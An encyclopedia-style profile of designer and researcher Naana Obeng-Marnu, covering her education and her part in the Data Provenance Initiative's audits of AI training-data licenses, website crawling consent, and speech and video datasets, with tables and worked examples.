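# Naana Obeng-Marnu: career, research at MIT and part in the audits of AI training data

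## Education and career

Naana Obeng-Marnu is a writer, digital artist and designer who studies how media and technology affect the way people talk to one another. She is best known for her work with the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer collective of academic and independent researchers that audits the data developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI). She co-authored its audits and led the design of visualizations. She joined while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she earned a master's degree at the Media Lab, and is now a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania.

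### Brown University and Meta

Obeng-Marnu graduated from Brown University with a BA in English (nonfiction writing) and later worked as an Operations Associate at Meta. According to her undated MIT Media Lab biography, she built frameworks and automated processes at Meta to support academic researchers, digital publishers and creators. The biography does not give dates for Brown or Meta, or name the teams or products she worked with.

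She kept a tie to Brown through student media. At the time of the biography she was secretary of the board of directors of Brown Broadcasting Service, where she and others from the media industry mentored Brown students interested in careers in media, design and technology. The service is a nonprofit corporation, separate from the university, that offers students experience in broadcasting. For decades it ran the Providence radio station WBRU-FM; its board voted in 2017 to look for a buyer, as Jacobson reported in *Is Brown Down For ‘BRU Buyer?*

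### The Media Lab and the Center for Constructive Communication

The MIT Media Lab is an interdisciplinary laboratory in the university's School of Architecture and Planning. Engineers, designers, artists and social scientists work there in research groups, which graduate students commonly join as research assistants. Obeng-Marnu's group was the Center for Constructive Communication, so the two affiliations beside her name on papers and slides refer to the same place of work.

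The center studies public conversation and builds tools meant to improve it. One of its programs uses AI to make audio medleys out of small-group conversations, in the hope of building trust and understanding at MIT, according to *realtalk@MIT* (2024), an article in the student newspaper The Tech. *Closer Worlds* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023), another of the center's projects, used generative AI to help people hold intimate conversations. For projects outside the university, the center works with Cortico, a nonprofit that has a long-term cooperation agreement with MIT. Cortico brings in local organizations to run face-to-face conversations, and its network had involved more than 10,000 participants in 38 US states, according to the MIT Media Lab's *MIT's Center for Constructive Communication takes aim at the destructive nature*.

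Obeng-Marnu's stated interests fit that setting. She began with journalism, entertainment and narrative history, then turned to how social technologies affect discourse, development and the spread of information. She also lists equitable design (broadly, design that works fairly for the different people it affects) and persuasive technologies, which are products built to change what people think or do, such as a feed that keeps its users scrolling. She does not list training data, and she seems to have come to the audits through colleagues. The MIT team behind them came largely from two Media Lab groups, her own center and Human Dynamics, the group of the computer scientist Alex "Sandy" Pentland.

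An Amazon Robotics Day One Fellowship paid for her master's degree. Amazon started the program in 2021 for master's students in robotics, engineering, computer science and related disciplines, according to Amazon Science's *Amazon Robotics names 2024 Day One Fellowship Program recipients*. The fellowship covers tuition, living expenses and other costs, according to Boston University's *Robotics students earn Amazon Day One Fellowships*. Fellows also get mentoring and a chance at internships.

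Obeng-Marnu probably received the Amazon Robotics Day One Fellowship in 2022, a year inferred from the program's other cohorts and the date of her degree. The MIT Media Lab's *Samantha Gutiérrez Arango and Raechel Walker* names the two Media Lab students in the 2021 cohort, and she is not one of them. She is also not among the seven recipients in Amazon Science's *Amazon Robotics names 2023 Day One Fellowship Program recipients*, or among the seven for 2024. The program took 14 students in 2022, according to Harvard SEAS's *Two SEAS students receive Amazon fellowships*, and the Harvard fellows began their degrees that fall. A two-year degree on the same timetable would have ended in 2024, the year MIT gives for hers.

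Obeng-Marnu most likely finished her master's at MIT in 2024 and stayed on for a while as a project analyst at the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. The center and the Media Lab use the same biography, which says she is "currently pursuing" the degree, but both have since updated the information above it. The center's page, *Naana Obeng-Marnu*, has the heading "Masters 2024, Project Analyst", and the Media Lab now lists her as a past member and former research assistant. *How to Fix Data Authenticity, Data Consent & Data Provenance for AI* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), a policy brief on which she is third author, described her in June of that year as still working toward the degree. Neither biography names a thesis or a supervisor.

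Her documented research at MIT is on AI training data. The MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI* lists her on a six-person MIT team with William Brannon, Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari, Jad Kabbara and Pentland, alongside volunteers from other institutions. On January 22, 2024, she, Longpre and Brannon opened a speaker series run by Mozilla's Data Futures Lab, which funds and supports new ways of managing data that give people more control over it. The Mozilla Foundation's *Show Us the Data* announced their talk, "Where is All This Data Coming From?", and called the three core contributors to the initiative. According to the foundation's *Data Futures Lab*, they presented a map of finetuning datasets from their origins to their creators and licenses.

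She was also third author on Longpre, Mahari and colleagues' *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024), which gives the longer argument behind the policy brief. That December, she was one of more than 40 co-authors on Longpre, Singh and colleagues' *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), which extended the audits from text to speech and video.

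### Doctoral research at Pennsylvania

Obeng-Marnu went on to the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania. In October 2025, the school's web page about her described her as a first-year doctoral student. If that was up to date, she began that fall.

There she studies how mass media affect the way people talk to and about each other. She uses computational and creative methods to trace how "media diets", the mix of media a person takes in, affect personal and political conversation. As part of this work, she audits media systems by analyzing recorded speech and language, and she hopes to develop principles and recommendations for policymakers and for content creators with a civic purpose. The project is closer to the center's concerns, and to the interests she listed at MIT, than to her earlier work on dataset licensing, though both involve audits.

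### Training data and its missing records

The audits began with the text that language models learn from. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers build the model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text, called a pretraining corpus, and adjust it at each step so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The text is mostly from the web, and much of it is collected by crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a free library of pages collected this way.

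After pretraining, a model can continue almost any passage, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further on finetuning datasets, which are much smaller and curated to teach it a task or to follow instructions. A typical entry pairs a request with a good answer.

Such datasets are made in very different ways. The slides for the Mozilla talk, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues' *The Data Provenance Initiative*, list some thirty examples. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote the requests and answers in Dolly v2, while Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate those in Alpaca. Anthropic's HH-RLHF consists largely of pairs of chatbot replies, each marked to show which reply a human reader preferred. Google's Flan Collection is made up of older research datasets rewritten as instructions. A company that wants to use Dolly v2 has one license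 to read. For Alpaca, it must also consider OpenAI's terms for the output of its models, and for Flan, the conditions on every dataset in the collection.

Data provenance is the record of where a dataset came from, who made it, which licenses cover it, and what it contains. For much training data this record is incomplete or missing, and the problem begins when the data is collected. In their policy brief, Longpre and colleagues describe an "arms race" for data in which developers often bundle scraped material without vetting its original sources, its creators' intentions or its copyright status, and sometimes without knowing even its basic composition. This is partly because of the quantity of data, since no team can read billions of pages before training on them.

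Reuse then strips away more of the record. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, Stanford researchers paid people to write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Google's researchers later turned those questions into instructions and put them in the Flan Collection. A developer can now sample Flan, mix the sample with other material and post the result under a new name on an aggregator, a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub that hosts or lists datasets made by others. By this point at least four parties have handled the text. Unless each of them copied the credits and conditions forward, a person who downloads the new dataset can't easily learn that Wikipedia's volunteers wrote part of it, or what Wikipedia's license requires. In their slides, Longpre and colleagues show the same path in general form, from original sources to datasets to collections of datasets. They also note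 that owners sometimes revise a license after release, which complicates matters further.

No one is required to document a dataset in a standard form, though researchers have proposed several formats since 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets, in which a dataset's makers answer questions about why and how they built it. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed similar data statements for language data, and the Data Nutrition Project modeled its labels on those for food. Adoption has been uneven. Filling in these forms takes time and earns little credit. "Everyone Wants to do the Model Work, Not the Data Work", a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, takes its title from this complaint. Lawsuits over training data may also make companies less willing to disclose what they used, although that is harder to document than the lack of time.

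The gaps matter because developers have no reliable way to remove data from a model once they have trained it, so private addresses or a novelist's books in a corpus are best found before training. Missing records also make a model harder to evaluate. If a test's questions were in the training data, a high score may show only that the model has memorized them, and an outsider who cannot inspect the data cannot rule this out. In *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*, an article from the MIT School of Architecture and Planning, Mahari called confusion over where data came from "a serious transparency issue". The article also gives assessing loan applications as a case in which better-chosen training data could make a model more accurate.

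The policy brief is advocacy, and it lists the initiative behind it among the existing remedies. It does not present any one remedy as sufficient. Datasheets and labels depend on the people who make a dataset, and many datasets already in circulation have none because their makers never filled one in. Someone else has to reconstruct the record for those datasets by hand from papers, web pages and code repositories, as the initiative's volunteers did in their first audit.

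## The audit of dataset licenses and her visualizations

The Data Provenance Initiative released its first audit on October 25, 2023, as a paper and a public tool, the Data Provenance Explorer. Shayne Longpre leads the initiative, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shayne Longpre*. Longpre and colleagues described the audit as the work of experts at 13 institutions. By the Mozilla talk in January 2024, the initiative had at least 40 contributors and planned to extend the audit to pretraining data, speech and images.

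### Her place on the team

No published account seems to explain how Obeng-Marnu joined the audit, but she most likely did so through her research group, the Center for Constructive Communication. Three of the paper's 17 authors (Obeng-Marnu, William Brannon and Jad Kabbara) list the center as an affiliation, and the author list on the website of the AI company Cohere adds Deb Roy, the center's director. The center also lists the audit among its research projects.

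Obeng-Marnu is the fourth author. In the contribution statement, Longpre and colleagues name her as a core contributor who "led visualization design, particularly interactive visualizations in the Data Provenance Explorer". Twelve authors are core contributors, a title that recognizes hands-on work on the first version, and the other five were advisors. Longpre was the main designer and programmer of the Explorer's interface. Niklas Muennighoff helped with visualization, and Tongshuang Wu of Carnegie Mellon University advised on it.

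### What the volunteers recorded

The audit covers 1,858 finetuning datasets in 44 collections, which experts chose because developers use them widely. The team removed datasets related to common benchmarks, such as MMLU, but kept duplicates across collections. The audit's percentages weight every dataset equally, whatever its size or popularity. Five collections (xP3x, the Flan Collection, CommitPackFT and two named Tasksource) hold 1,711 of the 1,858 datasets. Alpaca, which had about 100,000 downloads a month at the time, counts as one dataset, while CommitPackFT, which had about 4,000, counts as 277. Percentages weighted by downloads could therefore be quite different.

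The volunteers gathered three kinds of information about each dataset. The identifiers are its name, its paper and its pages on the aggregators. The characteristics include its languages, tasks, topics, text lengths and date, which Longpre and colleagues also count as data provenance. The third kind is provenance in the narrower sense, and consists of the licenses, the original sources of the text, the institutions that made the dataset, the citation details and the number of downloads.

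The team used software to measure text lengths and fetch citation counts. To identify topics, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a random sample of 100 examples from each dataset and asked for up to ten topics. Finding the original sources took more reading, because researchers usually describe them in the text of a paper rather than in a standard field. Doctoral students and postdocs went through about 500 papers and used GPT-4 to find passages they might have missed. They traced about 15% of the datasets to Wikipedia and 6% to Reddit. Another 7% used text from web pages that the datasets' makers did not name.

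### Tracing a license

A license gives other people permission to use a work on stated conditions. Checking one by hand was slow, and Longpre and colleagues designed the procedure with legal experts:

1. The annotator collects every license reported for the dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, in its paper, and in the collection that contains it.
2. The annotator looks for a license that the makers gave to the data itself, as opposed to the code published beside it. A Hugging Face label counts only if the dataset's creator uploaded it. A GitHub license counts only if the repository mentions or links it in reference to the data.
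3. The annotator records the type of license, which may be a standard one such as MIT or Creative Commons, a custom text, or a form for requesting permission. If the search finds nothing, the entry is "unspecified".
4. The annotator notes whether the license limits use to non-commercial or academic purposes, whether it requires credit, and whether adaptations must carry the same license, a condition known as "share-alike". If a dataset has several licenses, the strictest answer on each point applies.
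5. The team adds other facts that a company's lawyers might weigh, such as how many developers already use the data and whether its creator is a competitor.

The team sorted the datasets into four license use categories. It classed 856 datasets (46%) as commercial, meaning the license allows use in products. Another 352 (19%) were non-commercial, 80 (4%) were academic-only, and 570 (31%) were unspecified.

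Suppose a university team posts a dataset on GitHub. The repository's MIT license covers the code and allows almost any use, but a note restricts the data to non-commercial use. Someone else copies the data to Hugging Face and selects "MIT" from the menu. A company that checks only Hugging Face will think it can use the data in a product. At step 2, the annotator disregards the MIT license because it applies only to the code, and labels the dataset non-commercial. Longpre and colleagues think such mistakes explain many of the overly permissive labels they found.

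### The Hugging Face comparison

The team then compared its categories with those on three aggregators. The table gives the counts for Hugging Face, with the annotators' categories in rows and the categories of the site's labels in columns.

| Annotators' category | Commercial label | No label | Non-commercial label | Academic-only label | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Commercial | 176 | 677 | 1 | 2 | 856 |
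| Unspecified | 164 | 395 | 6 | 5 | 570 |
| Non-commercial | 113 | 152 | 80 | 7 | 352 |
| Academic-only | 9 | 65 | 2 | 4 | 80 |

The two sources match for 655 datasets (176 + 395 + 80 + 4), or 35%. The site's category is too permissive for 505, or 27%. The count of 505 depends on ranking "unspecified" between commercial and non-commercial, so a missing label counts as too permissive when the real license forbids commercial use and as too strict when it allows it.

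Of the 1,203 datasets that do not match, most (894) have no label on Hugging Face although the annotators found a license. Another 175 have a label on the site although the annotators could find no license from the makers. For the remaining 134, about 7% of all the datasets, both sources give a license but in different categories. The Hugging Face label is more permissive in 124 of these, and they are the cases most likely to get a careful company into trouble.

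The abstract's summary, "license omission of 70%+ and error rates of 50%+", is easy to misread. Only 569 of the datasets have any label on Hugging Face, so at most 31% of all the datasets could have a wrong label. The error rate can exceed 50% only if missing labels count as errors, or if the percentage refers to labeled datasets alone (309 of 569, or 54%). The slides for the Mozilla talk have the same problem. On one slide, Longpre and colleagues say 65% of datasets have "incorrect licenses", and on a later one they correctly describe the 65% as missing or incorrect.

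The figures for the other two sites are somewhat better overall. The license category on GitHub matches the annotators' for 43% of datasets, and the category on Papers with Code matches for 54%, though both sites lack a license for at least 70% of datasets.

Besides correcting errors, the audit helps developers find data they can use. The volunteers found that the makers of 677 datasets with no license label on Hugging Face had allowed commercial use. A cautious developer who skips every unlabeled dataset on the site would miss these.

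### What the Explorer shows

The Data Provenance Explorer is a website for filtering the audited datasets by license, language, task, source, creator and other properties. Longpre and colleagues meant it for developers choosing training data, researchers looking for patterns and biases, and dataset creators who want to check how others use their work. VentureBeat reported at the launch that it was also intended for journalists.

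Someone building a commercial question-answering system could use the tool to select only commercially licensed datasets for that task, exclude those with text from OpenAI's models, and download the rest from an accompanying repository. The tool also generates a data provenance card, which summarizes the chosen datasets' sources, licenses, languages and tasks. Longpre and colleagues compare the card to a bibliography. A developer who merges two collections can join their cards, whereas datasheets describe one dataset at a time and someone has to read them.

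Obeng-Marnu is most clearly credited for the interactive charts. At the Mozilla talk, she, Longpre and Brannon showed the site with filters for non-commercial licenses and Indo-European languages. It had two world maps, one for languages and one for the datasets' creators, and charts of text length, tasks and sources.

The text-length chart shows what a picture can add to the license table. The paper's version plots each dataset by the average length of its requests on one axis and of its answers on the other. One copy colors the points by license use category, and a second colors them by whether a machine wrote the text. Many of the datasets with long answers are both restricted (non-commercial or academic-only) and machine-generated. This is probably because their makers often used OpenAI's models, which write long answers and come with terms against building competitors.

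This overlap also helps explain the audit's broader finding about which data commercial developers can use. Restricted datasets cover an average of 3.4 tasks, compared with 1.7 for commercial ones, and are more likely to include creative writing and reasoning. About 45% of restricted datasets are machine-generated, compared with 13% of commercial ones. Restricted datasets made up 61% of those from 2023, up from an average of 20% in earlier years. A startup that followed every license would therefore have had to forgo much of the newest and most varied material. However, dataset makers also stated their terms far more often in 2023, when only 12% of datasets had no license. In most years before 2022, at least half had none.

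### The language map

The language map colors each country by how well the datasets cover the languages its people speak. Longpre and colleagues calculate the score for a country *k* as

S_k = Σ_l (p_kl × N_l)

where p_kl is the share of people in the country who speak language *l*, and N_l is the number of datasets that contain that language. The sum runs over all languages. A dataset in three languages adds one to the count for each of them.

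In an imaginary collection of 100 datasets, 80 contain English, 10 contain Spanish and 1 contains Wolof, a West African language. Northland and Southland are invented countries. In Northland, 90% of people speak English and 30% speak Spanish. These shares add up to more than 100% because some people speak both. Northland's score is 0.90 × 80 + 0.30 × 10 = 75. In Southland, 20% speak English and 95% speak Wolof, so the score is 0.20 × 80 + 0.95 × 1 = 16.95.

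The score correctly puts Northland far ahead, but Southland's score is too high. English contributes 16 of its 16.95 points, although four in five Southlanders do not speak English. If developers released ten more English datasets, Southland's score would rise by two points with no new text in Wolof.

The formula also leaves out the amount of text, so a dataset with a few hundred sentences in a language counts as much as one with millions. It leaves out dialect and the source of the text too. Longpre and colleagues raise these last two points, writing that even where countries in the Global South seem to have some coverage, the text and the dialect nearly always come from North American or European creators and websites. They add that this is hard to measure precisely. Robert Mahari said in an MIT News article that a Turkish dataset made mostly by people in the United States and China, for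 example, might contain nothing of cultural significance to Turkey.

The Explorer's map of creators partly makes up for this. A country can look well covered on the language map but almost empty on the creator map, which suggests that outsiders produced most of the data in its languages. Longpre and colleagues do not credit figures to individual authors, so it is not known who designed either map.

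### Legal limits and objections

The volunteers in the audit recorded the licenses that dataset makers stated, but did not establish whether the makers had the right to apply them. For example, a team that writes questions about Wikipedia articles may own the questions but not the articles. Longpre and colleagues assume that dataset makers hold some copyright in what they add, and warn that the records are not legal advice.

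Longpre and colleagues argued that licenses matter more for finetuning datasets than for scraped web pages. In the United States, "fair use" allows some copying without the owner's permission, and one factor is whether the new use has a different purpose from the original. A journalist writes an article for readers, so a developer can argue that training a model on it is a new purpose. That argument is weaker for a finetuning dataset, because its creator made it for training. Case law had not yet settled the question, and they presented their view as an expectation about how courts would decide. They also stressed that the rules differ by country.

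Their treatment of OpenAI's terms of use is more open to dispute. The terms forbid customers from using model output to build competing models, and about 12% of the audited datasets include annotations from OpenAI's models. The audit classifies these datasets as non-commercial. But the terms are a contract between OpenAI and its customers, and someone who only downloads the resulting dataset never agreed to them. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this and say that, for simplicity, they followed what OpenAI evidently intended. If the terms do not bind third parties, some of the datasets counted as restricted would be open to commercial use, and the jump in restrictions in 2023 would be smaller.

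The unspecified category has a similar weakness. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers can often treat a dataset without a license as commercially usable, since its makers set no conditions. Yet they also explain that copyright arises automatically and that owners share their rights through licenses, which implies that a dataset without a license comes with no permission. They leave the decision to each developer, depending on risk tolerance and local law. It is safer to treat the status of these 570 datasets as unresolved.

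A broader objection comes from archival theory, in which provenance includes the social circumstances in which people created, selected and kept a record. By that standard the audit's record is thin, because it lists the universities and companies behind a dataset but has little about the paid workers who wrote or labeled much of it, or the people whose posts it contains. The audit had a narrower purpose, which was to help developers decide what to use, and its provenance cards link to fuller documentation where the makers wrote any.

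### Publication and later use

The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari, Chen et al., 2024), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2024. The main figures hardly changed. In its announcement, MIT still reported more than 1,800 datasets, license omissions above 70% and a drop in unspecified licenses to about 30%, and it extended the rise in restrictions to datasets from 2024. Figures elsewhere differ slightly. The MIT Media Lab's project page lists omissions of "68%+" and over 45 collections, and the notice for the Mozilla talk mentioned more than 2,000 datasets.

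The announcement also quoted Stella Biderman, executive director of the research group EleutherAI, as an outside expert. She said that many policy proposals assume people can correctly identify data licenses, and that the work first showed this to be false and then greatly improved the information available. She was not an author, but she is acknowledged in the 2023 paper for her comments on it.

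Biderman and Longpre later co-wrote *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), which assembled eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text for training language models. The paper used the initiative's metadata to choose finetuning datasets that had an open license and contained only material the licensor owned. The second condition guards against "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a license they had no right to give. The paper was stricter than the 2023 audit on machine-written text, which it left out altogether because the legal status of such text was unsettled.

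Owners sometimes revise their licenses, so the 2023 audit's records may be out of date and are worth checking against the current licenses. Kandpal and colleagues noted the same risk for their own collection.

Of the six people on the Media Lab's project page, only Alex Pentland is still listed as a current member. The lab's undated *Data Provenance Explorers* still presents the finetuning tool, now called Dataset Explorer. It also presents a second tool, the Web Data Explorer, which tracks the preferences that websites state about the use of their data.

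## The work on consent to the use of web data

A dataset's license covers only what its makers permit, and the people who wrote the web pages behind it may never have agreed to anything. Three further papers that Obeng-Marnu co-authored in 2024 deal largely with this problem. She is third of eight authors on *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in Vienna. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication also cites an earlier version from March 2024, on which she is third of seven authors.

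### Three separate problems

Authenticity means that content is what it appears to be, and consent means that the people who made it agreed to a particular use. Data provenance is the record that the initiative's volunteers reconstructed in the license audit.

Suppose a photographer sells a picture of a flood to a newspaper, and a researcher copies it from the newspaper's website into an image dataset. The picture is authentic, but the photographer never agreed to AI training. If the researcher kept only the image file, people who download the dataset can't tell whose picture it is. A faked picture, however, could come with full consent and a complete record.

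Longpre and colleagues argue that developers need to know about all three, but that each existing tool deals with only part of the problem. Some tools attach proof of origin to the content itself. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies in the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity designed a way to embed a file's source and history cryptographically, so that tampering is evident. Watermarks can mark machine-generated content, though people can remove them, especially from text. Both methods suit single files better than compilations, and neither covers copyright or privacy.

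Other tools record whether someone has opted in or out. Website owners can use robots.txt to tell automated crawlers which pages they may visit, but they cannot set a condition such as "non-commercial models only". Artists and researchers have proposed variants for AI, including a "noai" tag and ai.txt, but none had been widely adopted by 2024. Spawning AI keeps a registry where creators can directly refuse to have their work used for training. This comes closer to real consent, but collecting preferences in such detail takes much more work. Developers can also ignore any of these signals.

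Documentation formats such as datasheets hold much more information, but dataset makers use them unevenly. Libraries gather information about many datasets, and Longpre and colleagues compare three. Common Crawl is accurate and covers much of the web but has few details. Hugging Face covers a great many datasets, but its entries are uneven and often wrong. The Data Provenance Initiative's own records are detailed and accurate but cover few datasets because experts had to compile them by hand.

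Longpre and colleagues propose joining the existing standards into a single framework rather than creating a new one. It would have to work for any medium or source, and people would need a way to check its entries. The information should be structured so that software can search it and combine the conditions on merged datasets. The framework should also accept new kinds of information as laws change, and keep the credit to original sources when someone repackages data. In the flood example, the photographer's name and refusal would stay with the picture in every later dataset. The researchers suggest that creators, developers, regulators and researchers form a consortium to develop the framework, like the one that develops the web's technical standards.

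The most serious objection, which Longpre and colleagues raise themselves, is that the framework may demand too much. Developers may not adopt it, or it may burden small developers and researchers so heavily that large companies benefit. The comparison of the three libraries supports this objection, since the most accurate records needed the most expert labor. Volunteers could edit entries, as on Wikipedia, but crowdsourcing also led to the many errors on Hugging Face. The proposal therefore looks practical for the thousands of finetuning datasets, but much less so for billions of web pages.

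Longpre and colleagues suggest that regulators consider a safe harbor, which would legally protect companies that disclose their data, to reassure those that fear lawsuits over it.

### Auditing the websites behind three corpora

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, July 2024) measured how website owners' stated wishes had changed. It covers about 14,000 web domains that were sources for C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public pretraining corpora filtered from Common Crawl.

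The team used two samples. The "head" sample combines the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each corpus, 3,950 in total without duplicates. The other sample is 10,000 domains picked at random from the 10.1 million that appear in all three corpora, a requirement that may skew it toward popular or higher-quality sites.

Annotators visited the head sample and 2,000 of the random domains. They noted each site's purpose, advertisements and paywalls, and found its terms of service. To track changes over time, the team collected monthly copies, dated January 2016 to April 2024, of robots.txt files and terms from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the terms by whether they prohibited crawling, AI use or both. On a hand-checked sample of 100 sites, GPT-4o's precision and recall were 0.89, so roughly one label in nine was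 wrong.

Longpre and colleagues count a token as restricted by robots.txt if its website bars at least one of the crawlers they tracked from the whole site. They tracked the crawlers of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. A site that blocks only OpenAI therefore counts as restricted, although other developers can still crawl it. The researchers also apply later restrictions to text that had already been collected. C4 dates from April 2019, and the restrictions remove nothing from existing copies, but a developer who obeys them cannot collect newer pages from the same sites.

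Obeng-Marnu is the eighth author and one of 11 "top contributors", a rank below the team leads. The contribution statement lists her as one of four leads for visualizations and visual data analysis, with Nikhil Singh, Shayne Longpre and William Brannon. It also credits her and about 40 others with designing the annotation of web domain services, which sorted sites by purpose, such as news or e-commerce. It does not list her under writing or legal analysis.

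### What websites had restricted by April 2024

Sites with a full robots.txt restriction accounted for about 5% of all tokens in C4 and more than 28% of the tokens from its largest sources. Across the three corpora, the share of tokens from such sites rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. In the head sample, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year.

The increase began soon after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, names that websites could use to block their AI crawlers. News sites account for much of it. In the head sample, nearly 45% of tokens from news sites were fully restricted, up from 3% a year earlier. News sites make up half of the 2,000 largest domains but only about 5% of the random sample, which helps explain why the largest sources restricted their data so much faster than the rest of the web.

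Terms of service were much stricter, and 45% of C4's tokens came from sites whose terms ruled out crawling or AI use. This figure is less certain than the one for robots.txt. In a more detailed table, Longpre and colleagues put it at 43%, plus or minus about 15 percentage points, and the margin for RefinedWeb is twice as large. The figure is also a weaker sign of opposition to AI, since many of the terms ban crawling in general. Terms that specifically mention generative AI became common only in 2024.

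Websites blocked OpenAI's crawlers far more than any other organization's. The table gives the share of tokens from C4's largest domains that each organization's crawler could not collect if it obeyed robots.txt.

| Crawler's operator | Restricted tokens |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
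| Google (search) | 1.0% |

Anthropic and Common Crawl probably have the same figure because Anthropic's stated policy was to obey blocks on Common Crawl's crawler as well as its own. Website owners have to list each crawler by name, and Longpre and colleagues think many didn't know about the less prominent ones or couldn't keep up with them. The low figures for Cohere and Meta therefore do not mean that owners preferred those companies. About 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic said were not its own, without blocking its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

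### Why neither signal amounts to consent

Crawlers can read robots.txt automatically, but its format dates from 1995 and can express few conditions. Terms of service can set any condition in ordinary language, and a court may enforce them as an agreement with the site's users, but most crawlers ignore them.

At a hypothetical cooking forum, the administrator wrote the robots.txt file in 2018 to keep search engines out of the login pages, and a lawyer later added terms that forbid all automated copying. A crawler that follows only robots.txt would copy every recipe despite the terms. The file can't count as consent to AI training, because the administrator wrote it without AI in mind. But the terms don't show what the members who wrote the recipes want either, and some might be happy to have a chatbot trained on them.

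Longpre and colleagues call website administrators' signals "imperfect proxies for the actual copyright holders", because social media sites and forums mostly host other people's work. They also do not treat the earlier absence of restrictions as consent.

Conflicts like the forum's seem to be common, but the published figures are hard to interpret. Longpre and colleagues report that 35.1% of sites had terms against crawling but no robots.txt file, and that 20.3% had a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms. They also found that almost all of C4's largest domains had a robots.txt file by 2024, so the 35.1% probably includes sites that have the file but don't use it to restrict crawlers.

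Blocking crawlers also affects people whom website owners may not have meant to exclude. Some owners block every crawler because they can't list all the AI ones, and others block Common Crawl, a web archive, to stop companies from using its copies of their pages. Researchers in many fields depend on the archive, which more than 10,000 articles reportedly cite. Longpre and colleagues recommend a new protocol in which owners would state how their pages may be used, such as for search or non-commercial AI, instead of listing which crawlers may visit.

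Whether developers in the United States legally need consent depends partly on fair use, which also takes into account whether the new use harms the market for the original. To look into possible market harm, the team used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 conversations with ChatGPT. Fewer than 1% concerned news, although news sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest domains. More than 30% were requests for creative writing. Longpre and colleagues warn against reading these results as a stronger case for fair use, even though they might suggest that chatbots did not compete directly with news sites. The conversations came from a service on Hugging Face, whose users may be unusually technical, and the data ended in May 2024. Answers to questions classed as general information could also draw on news articles.

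### Speech and video

People who upload videos to YouTube keep their rights in them and can choose a license that lets others reuse them. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site, whatever license the uploader chose. They also let Google use the videos in its own business, which may include training AI. Longpre and colleagues found in their December 2024 audit that YouTube was the source of 71% of the video data and 69% of the speech data they examined.

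The audit covers 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024: 3,717 for text, twice as many as in the 2023 license audit, 95 for speech and 104 for video. The team checked licenses the same way as in the 2023 audit. They also recorded whether the terms of the websites the data came from, or of the AI models that generated it, prohibited commercial use, crawling or AI development. If a dataset had several sources, they applied the strictest terms to all of it.

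| | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Datasets with a non-commercial or academic-only license | 25% | 33% | 32% |
| Datasets with a restricted source | 88% | 23% | 70% |
| Tokens or hours in datasets with a restricted source | 99.8% | 79% | 99% |
| Tokens or hours with a commercial license and unrestricted sources | under 0.1% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

A developer who checks only licenses would therefore miss most of the restrictions. For speech, the result depends heavily on a few very large datasets. Fewer than a quarter of speech datasets have a restricted source, but those datasets contain 79% of the hours. One of them, a collection of YouTube recordings called YODAS, contains 370,000 of the 775,000 hours.

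The percentages for tokens and hours probably overstate how much material is off limits, because a single restricted source is enough for a whole dataset to be labeled restricted. Many of the text restrictions also come from the terms of OpenAI and other model developers, which raise the same doubt as in the 2023 audit. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether the licenses and terms are enforceable.

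They also measured how evenly the datasets' creators were spread across countries, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country has an equal share and 1 if one country has everything. It was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video, and had not changed significantly since 2013. The number of countries and languages represented had grown, but organizations in Africa and South America still accounted for less than 0.2% of the tokens or hours in each medium.

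Obeng-Marnu is the eighth of 43 authors. The contribution statement lists her among the seven people who led both the data analysis and the visualizations. She also worked on the text datasets. As in *Consent in Crisis*, she is not listed under writing or legal analysis.

### The forecasts and what followed

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre and colleagues forecast how far restrictions would spread by April 2025. The last column shows the levels they measured plus the rises they forecast.

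| Share of tokens restricted | April 2024 | Forecast rise | Implied level, April 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole corpora, by robots.txt | 5–7% | 2–4 points | 7–11% |
| Largest domains, by robots.txt | 20–33% | 7–11 points | 27–44% |
| Whole corpora, by terms of service | 45–55% | 6–10 points | 51–65% |

The forecast used a standard statistical model that projects a series forward from its recent values, its past forecast errors and any repeating pattern. The model did not account for why websites were blocking crawlers. The steep rise in robots.txt restrictions had lasted less than a year, which was too short a time to tell whether it was a lasting trend or a burst of reactions to the new crawlers.

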